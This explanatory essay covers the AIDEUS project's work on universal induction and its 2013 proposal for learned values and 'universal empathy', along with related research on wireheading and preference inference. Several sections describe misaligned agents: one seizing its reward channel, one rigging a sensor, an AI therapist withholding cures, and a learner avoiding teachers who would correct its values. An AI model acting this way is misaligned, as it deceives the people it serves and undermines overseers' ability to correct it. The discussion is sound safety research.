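The knowledge could also include rules, such as the equivalence of *A* + *B* = *C* and *A* = *C* − *B*. To apply this rule to *x* + 5 = 10, the system has to recognize *x* as *A*, 5 as *B* and 10 as *C*. This is pattern matching, which OpenCog already performed on its knowledge store, the Atomspace. Potapov therefore named it as the next step, and proposed putting whole programs into a similar store so that they could be matched too.

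The paper is a short proposal without experiments. Potapov left open whether the matching itself would need knowledge to guide it. It probably would, because many rules in a large store would apply at every step, and choosing among them is another search. AIDEUS had set out to make universal models efficient rather than to make architectures universal, but here Potapov was combining the two approaches.

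### Neural networks trained as universal predictors

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, found a way to avoid searching for a program each time new data arrive. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time.

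The network receives only a program's output, and many programs could have produced the same beginning. Its predictions are best on average if it weights these programs by how often they occur, and the sampling makes shorter programs more frequent. With unlimited data, running time and network capacity, and with perfect training, it would converge to Solomonoff induction. In AIDEUS's terms this is specialization, because the heavy computation happens in advance, during training. Potapov and Rodionov had doubted that anyone could find good programs for arbitrary data without a search. The networks are not a counterexample, because they output predictions rather than programs.

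Larger networks predicted better, and those trained on random programs also improved slightly on 15 separate algorithmic tasks. But Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the Transformers' design may be the cause, since it labeled each position with a fixed code and training did not include the codes for positions beyond 256. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not guarantee that any of their networks were universal.

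Bloem (2025) later extended the method to real data in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*. He made training data by passing random characters through randomly initialized networks. Models trained on this data predicted real text and code better than chance, improved with size, and learned faster when he then trained them on real data.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) returned to the question of which programs to try. One network writes programs and a second learns to predict their outputs. The first earns a reward when its programs build on what the second has recently learned. As the researchers used more computing power, the second network predicted text, images, music and speech steadily better, although it had trained on none of them.

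Sampling random programs from the same language gave much slower progress. Among 164 million random programs, Cowsik and colleagues found some that print arithmetic sequences but none that print the Fibonacci numbers. The trained generator had found a program that prints them by round 512. This is much stronger evidence than the combinator experiments gave that a universal language is not enough and the learner has to adapt which programs it tries. Prior knowledge still helped, since training data from a hand-designed grammar worked better on text and code. The models were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a narrower search for Python programs whose outputs prepare a model for one chosen dataset.

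Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor close to the ideal one on average can be very far from it in a rare environment. If the average gap is *η* bits and an environment has starting weight *w*, the extra error there can be of the order of *η*/*w*. With a gap of 0.01 bits and a weight of one in a million, the extra error can be about 10,000, while the ideal predictor's total error would be below 20. Averaged over all environments, the extra error would still be about 0.01. A predictor can fail this way by guessing at random after an opening that almost never occurs in training. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for rare tasks that matter.

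### Potapov's later work on OpenCog Hyperon

Potapov later worked with OpenCog's pattern matching at SingularityNET rather than as part of AIDEUS. He co-authored *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a new version of OpenCog, mostly rewritten from scratch. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, which works through pattern matching on the Atomspace. MeTTa programs are themselves part of the Atomspace, much as Potapov had proposed in 2016. Goertzel and colleagues name him and Vitaly Bogdanov as core developers of the language.

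*Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines how MeTTa programs run and describes MeTTa as a language in which both humans and AGIs can write the behavior of AGIs. Rodionov is not an author of either paper, and it is unclear whether he worked on Hyperon.

In November 2025, SingularityNET and its partners in the ASI Alliance released Hyperon's Alpha 1 version at a technology conference in Lisbon. According to a reply to Sandra (2025), a user of the Hyperon forum, the release includes several versions of the Atomspace and several MeTTa interpreters. An interviewer for DL News called the MeTTa engine "production-ready", which seems inconsistent with the alpha label. Little public information is available on Hyperon's progress in 2026.

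## The 2013 paper on empathy and learned values

In their 2012 paper on cognitive bias, Potapov and colleagues had already found that even a simple goal, such as survival, is hard to turn into the rewards that an agent like AIXI needs. A single agent can't learn from a measure that only separates "alive" from "dead", because it can't predict a state it has never been in. Only evolution can optimize such a measure, by trying out many agents. Pain and pleasure give more frequent guidance, but they mislead an agent that has to endure pain or give up pleasure to stay alive. An agent rewarded this way would also be pursuing pleasure rather than survival.

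They thought friendliness posed the same problem. Nobody could specify it precisely in advance, so an AGI would need either a very strong built-in bias or a way to learn better values during its life. It could learn them from society, which accumulates values as ethics much as it accumulates knowledge as science. Potapov and colleagues expected a universal agent to pick up such things from society given enough time, but added that this might not hold for values. AIXI could work out what people want and still have no reason to pursue it. The 2013 paper on empathy tries to solve this problem.

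### Why rewards should only start the learning

Potapov and Rodionov distinguish somatic rewards, which are built-in signals such as pain and pleasure, from social rewards, which teachers supply. Even well-chosen social rewards would not make an agent safe if its aim were to collect them. An agent rewarded whenever people smile could force them to smile, or seize the reward channel and send itself high numbers. Even curiosity could lead an agent to take resources that people need.

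In the standard view of reinforcement learning, values exist only to help an agent get more reward. Potapov and Rodionov reverse this and write that "the only purpose of the reward function is to bootstrap value learning". Rewards would show the agent which states of the world are good. The agent would then aim for those states and partly or wholly ignore later rewards.

To do this, the agent needs states to attach values to. AIXI has none, because each of its hypotheses is a single program for the whole world. Potapov and Rodionov therefore reuse their representations, the programs that rebuild data from short descriptions. A representation splits the agent's history into pieces, and the description of each piece serves as a state. The agent estimates the value of each state from the rewards and then keeps these values fixed. Changing the representation would detach the values from their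 states, so the agent adds new levels on top instead. Teachers can correct the agent without sending it a reward, by putting it in a state it already values less. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to raising children.

The method's weak point is that the first values are still predictions of total reward. If the agent discovers during training that it can take control of the reward channel, it will give that state a very high value and then keep the value fixed. Training has to end before the agent discovers this.

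Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied a similar idea more formally in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, a rule that scores states of the world. They proved that with this change alone, the agent still chooses exactly as a reward maximizer would.

Everitt and Hutter therefore added a constraint. The agent makes two forecasts of the reward it will see, one from its model of the world and its sensors, and one from its beliefs about which states are good. It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree. For example, a chess agent that can rig its sensor to report a win is certain that it would see a reward of 1 if it did. But if rewards can be −1, 0 or 1 and the agent has no idea which positions are good, its beliefs give a reward of 1 a probability of only a third. The forecasts disagree, so the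 agent is not allowed to rig the sensor. They proved that the constraint removes the incentive to tamper for an agent that acts once, but left open how to specify its initial beliefs robustly. The AIDEUS design has no such constraint.

### Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals

Potapov and Rodionov were responding to two earlier proposals, one of which was Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for value learning. According to *Value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Dewey's agent resembles AIXI but considers all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. If an action scores 10 under a utility function with a probability of 60% and −20 under another with a probability of 40%, its expected score is 6 − 8 = −2, so the agent would rather do nothing. Potapov and Rodionov objected that Dewey gave only a general framework, without the technical details needed for safety. As Everitt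 and Hutter note, the designer still has to specify how observations relate to the utility functions, which is most of the problem.

Hibbard made a more specific proposal in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), dividing the work between an agent that observes and one that acts. The observer builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. To help it, many separate AI systems, which Hibbard assumes to be safe and about as capable as humans, talk to people. The acting agent then uses the model to judge possible futures. It shows each future to the model's simulated people, asks each of them for a score from 0 to 1, and averages the scores in a way that favors raising the lowest ones. The simulations represent people as they were before the agent began to act, so it gains nothing by changing what people want.

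Hibbard proved that the observer would take no unintended actions, but admitted that he had no such proof for the acting agent. Potapov and Rodionov objected that an agent's life can't be split this way, because people with unknown values will be born after the observer has finished. Hibbard had partly anticipated this by suggesting that the acting agent periodically relearn the model, the list of people and their values, though he warned that letting its aims change carried risks too. A bigger difficulty is that he relied on having a supply of safe, human-level AI systems, which assumes much of what he was trying to achieve.

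### A model with other agents

Potapov and Rodionov thought that permanent control by teachers might be impractical, and wanted the agent to identify other agents' values by itself. In their extension of AIXI, a model of the world has the form

$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\ xy^{(i)}_{<k}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

*N* is the number of other agents. For agent *i*, *p̃*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the program it follows and *xy*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is what it has perceived and done so far. *q*<sub>*env*</sub> covers everything else in the world. With *N* = 0, only *q*<sub>*env*</sub> remains and the model is ordinary AIXI, so the new form can still represent every environment that AIXI can.

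Building in the idea of an agent makes models that contain agents shorter and therefore more probable. Potapov and Rodionov call this an ethical bias and count it as part of the cognitive bias described in the 2012 paper.

An agent that knows what people want could use that knowledge to deceive them, so to be ethical it also needs a rule that makes it adopt the values it finds. Potapov and Rodionov say an agent has universal empathy if it does this for others of any kind. They wrote down such a rule only for the small worlds of their experiments, where the agent adds its estimate of the other agent's values to its own rewards.

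### The experiment with remembered values

The first experiment tested whether an agent could keep following what it had learned after the teaching stopped. The world has a single starting state followed by 10 levels of 5 states each. The agent moves down one level at a time and returns to the start from the last level, so a full cycle takes 11 steps. Every step earns a random somatic reward between 0 and 1. One of the five states on the last level is dangerous. Leaving it brings a social penalty of −100, and the agent cannot detect the danger from the somatic rewards.

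The agent learns by SARSA, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the sum of the reward *r* just received and the estimate for the next step, weighted by γ. Because γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. α sets how far the entry moves toward the newer estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

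At the end of the teaching period the agent stores a copy of its table, *Q′*. Potapov and Rodionov then replaced all the somatic rewards with new random ones, so that the agent had to go on learning, and switched off the penalty. From then on the agent used the stored values as an extra reward:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+(1-\gamma)\gamma_m Q'(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

The factor 1 − γ scales a long-run total down to the size of a single reward. If γ is 0.9, a steady reward of 1 has a long-run total of 10, and multiplying by 0.1 brings it back to 1. The factor γ<sub>*m*</sub> balances the old lessons against the new somatic rewards.

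Potapov and Rodionov compared this agent with one that still received the penalty and one that simply stopped receiving it. They used a deterministic world and two stochastic ones, in which an action can lead to either of two states. In the second stochastic world, the two states are always neighbors. The table gives the percentage of bad states, with the average reward per action, including the penalty, in parentheses.

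| World | Penalty kept | Penalty removed | Remembered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1% (0.48) | 30.2% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.43) |
| First stochastic | 9.2% (0.073) | 78.4% (−1.14) | 8.9% (0.076) |
| Second stochastic | 3.1% (0.16) | 60.0% (−0.85) | 2.1% (0.17) |

The percentages are inconsistent with the rewards if they are shares of cycles. An agent that reached the dangerous state in 78.4% of 11-step cycles would lose 0.784 × 100 / 11, or about 7 points per action, and the somatic rewards could offset less than 1 point of that, but the reported average is −1.14. The percentages can't be shares of all actions either, because at most one action in 11, or 9.1%, can be the dangerous one.

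The rewards look more believable than the percentages, which may count something else. An average of −1.14 implies that the agent reached the dangerous state in roughly 13% to 24% of cycles. An agent that ignores the penalty should reach it about 20% of the time, because it has no reason to prefer that state to the other four on its level. By either measure, the agent with remembered values did about as well as the one that kept receiving the penalty.

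Potapov and Rodionov called this result "expectable". The dangerous state did not move and the teaching was correct, so the agent only had to remember that state. The design was meant to prevent an agent from seizing its reward channel, but the agent in this test had no way to do so.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states to show the risk of using values as rewards. To put numbers on the example, suppose an agent spends about 100 steps in an ordinary state with no reward, passes through a middle state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal where it gets 100, and starts again. The middle state has a high value because it leads to the goal. If the agent instead gets a reward of 5 for being in the middle state, going around the loop gives it 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while staying in the middle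 gives it 5 per step. So the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal, losing 1 point per step under the original rewards. In the AIDEUS world, every action moves the agent to another level, so it can't stay anywhere and this problem could not appear.

### Detecting another agent and inferring its wishes

In the second set of experiments, the learner shared its world with another agent whose actions it could not see. Potapov and Rodionov first asked whether the learner could detect the other agent, and compared two ways of encoding the learner's history. The simpler encoding represents the world as a table of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and the learner's action. The other encoding includes a simulation of the second agent. It needs larger tables, a set of rewards for that agent and a few dozen bytes for the SARSA program, but it predicts each step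 better. If it saves 0.4 bits per step and needs 2,000 extra bits at the start, it becomes the shorter description after 5,000 steps.

This happened in both a deterministic and a stochastic world. The two-agent description was longer at first but became much shorter later, so a learner that prefers short programs would eventually adopt it. But Potapov and Rodionov gave the learner the correct two-agent model instead of making it search for one, and they did not compare that model with ones that had the second agent's starting values wrong.

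They also noted that SARSA settles into fixed habits, after which the second agent becomes indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the world. This is awkward for a design in which an infant is supposed to learn from mature agents, because the more settled an adult's habits are, the less evidence this test gives that the adult is an agent.

The method for inferring wishes is simpler and does not use the two-agent model. The learner repeats one action in a state for a while, counts how often that state recurs, and then tries another action. If the state recurs more often with one action, the learner concludes that the second agent likes that action and is steering the world back toward that state. With this method, the second agent earned almost as much as when the learner received that agent's rewards directly. It earned least when the learner considered only its own somatic rewards.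 The learner's own rewards fell, which Potapov and Rodionov accepted as a consequence of helping.

However, return visits are an unreliable sign of what someone wants. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that gives a patient small successes but never a cure, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. A learner that judged what patients want by counting their visits could also favor temporary relief over a cure, since relief brings patients back more often.

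In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, in the easier case where the observer sees every action. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero, it can find the best action but not how much better that action is, because the learner will end up choosing it nearly always, whether the advantage is tiny or huge.

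Counts do show how strongly the other agent prefers each action if its probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's estimated reward. In the simplest version, if the agent chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the first action's estimated reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 points. Potapov and Rodionov assumed that frequencies measure desirability, but whether they do depends on how the other agent makes its choices.

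### Whether behavior reveals values

Potapov and Rodionov assumed at first that the other agents were universal and had perfect value systems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens when an observer can't assume that people are rational. They split a person's behavior into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Watching more games won't show which is true, because both explanations fit every game.

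Preferring the simpler explanation, as in Solomonoff induction, does little to separate these two, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs and barely changes the explanation's length. Other explanations are probably simpler than both, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed routine.

The result applies directly to the AIDEUS detection test. If the simulation reverses the second agent's rewards and has its SARSA program choose the lowest estimate instead of the highest, it produces the same history and is only slightly longer. So a short description can be good evidence that another agent exists without showing whether that agent is seeking a state or avoiding it.

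AIDEUS can rule out the reversal by assuming that everyone maximizes reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what counts as rational and can't be learned from observation alone. But under this assumption, every mistake counts as a preference. In an experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. An agent that assumed people maximize reward would conclude that the digits changed how much people wanted the goods. Universal empathy also can't rely on the assumption, because it is meant to cover agents with arbitrary policies.

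The reversal is the stronger part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it follows almost immediately from their definitions. They only conjecture that the correct explanation is more complicated than the simplest ones, and they argue for this informally. The correct explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior. The argument might also prove too much, because one could equally replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens. This objection has some force, but it doesn't remove the reversal. An agent that wants to help has to know which explanation is right, even though an observer who only wants to predict behavior can use either.

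Recent work has looked for better assumptions rather than trying to avoid them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists do this. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a person's choice probabilities provide 10 × 2 = 20 independent numbers, but there are 30 rewards to find. Researchers therefore have to restrict the rewards, and they often also assume that people's beliefs about the world are correct.

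Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a network on examples of behavior whose rewards they know. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method requires new behavior to be of the same kind as the training examples, and it is hard to see where the known rewards for human values in general would come from.

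Empathy makes people's own wishes harder to infer. Two friends may both order pizza because each thinks the other wants it, and an observer would wrongly conclude that both like pizza. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even an observer who knows how altruistic each person is can't fully separate their own wishes from their concern for others without seeing them in several groups. Potapov and Rodionov mentioned that other agents might be adopting values too, but did not analyze this case.

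### The infant AGI and the open questions

Potapov and Rodionov argued that an infant AGI can't set itself dangerous goals because it lacks the model of the world needed to express them, and that its values can mature along with its abilities. The first claim is plausible for elaborate plans, but seizing the reward channel may be one of the first things a reward-driven learner understands. Nothing in the design makes values keep pace with abilities, so a machine could learn to pick locks long before it learned to respect privacy.

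It could also resist later lessons. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that learn values as children do, and explains when their current values give them a motive to interfere with the learning. A delivery robot that values speed might avoid a teacher who is about to make it value caution. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. Potapov and Rodionov propose no equivalent, and keeping the early values fixed could make the conflict worse.

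Potapov and Rodionov acknowledged that they could not prove their approach safe, and defended it by saying that people teach children the same way. But children probably share many of their parents' unlearned assumptions about what people want, while a machine would have only those its designers built in. In the paper's conclusion, they nevertheless claimed that using learned true values "ensures that the agent will perform safe actions", which neither their theory nor their experiments support.

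Potapov and Rodionov ended with questions they did not try to answer, including what should count as an agent and how to combine the values of different agents. Hibbard had a restrictive answer to both. In his approach, the designers list the people who count, and his average gives a higher score to two people at 0.5 each than to one at 0.9 and another at 0.1.

Universal empathy has no list of what counts as an agent. If an agent is anything that a model with goals can describe briefly, a bacterium swimming toward sugar may qualify. Potapov and Rodionov asked whether the Universe might be an agent too. If an agent model described it efficiently, a universally empathic machine would adopt its values. The two men did not know what those values would be or whether pursuing them would be safe.
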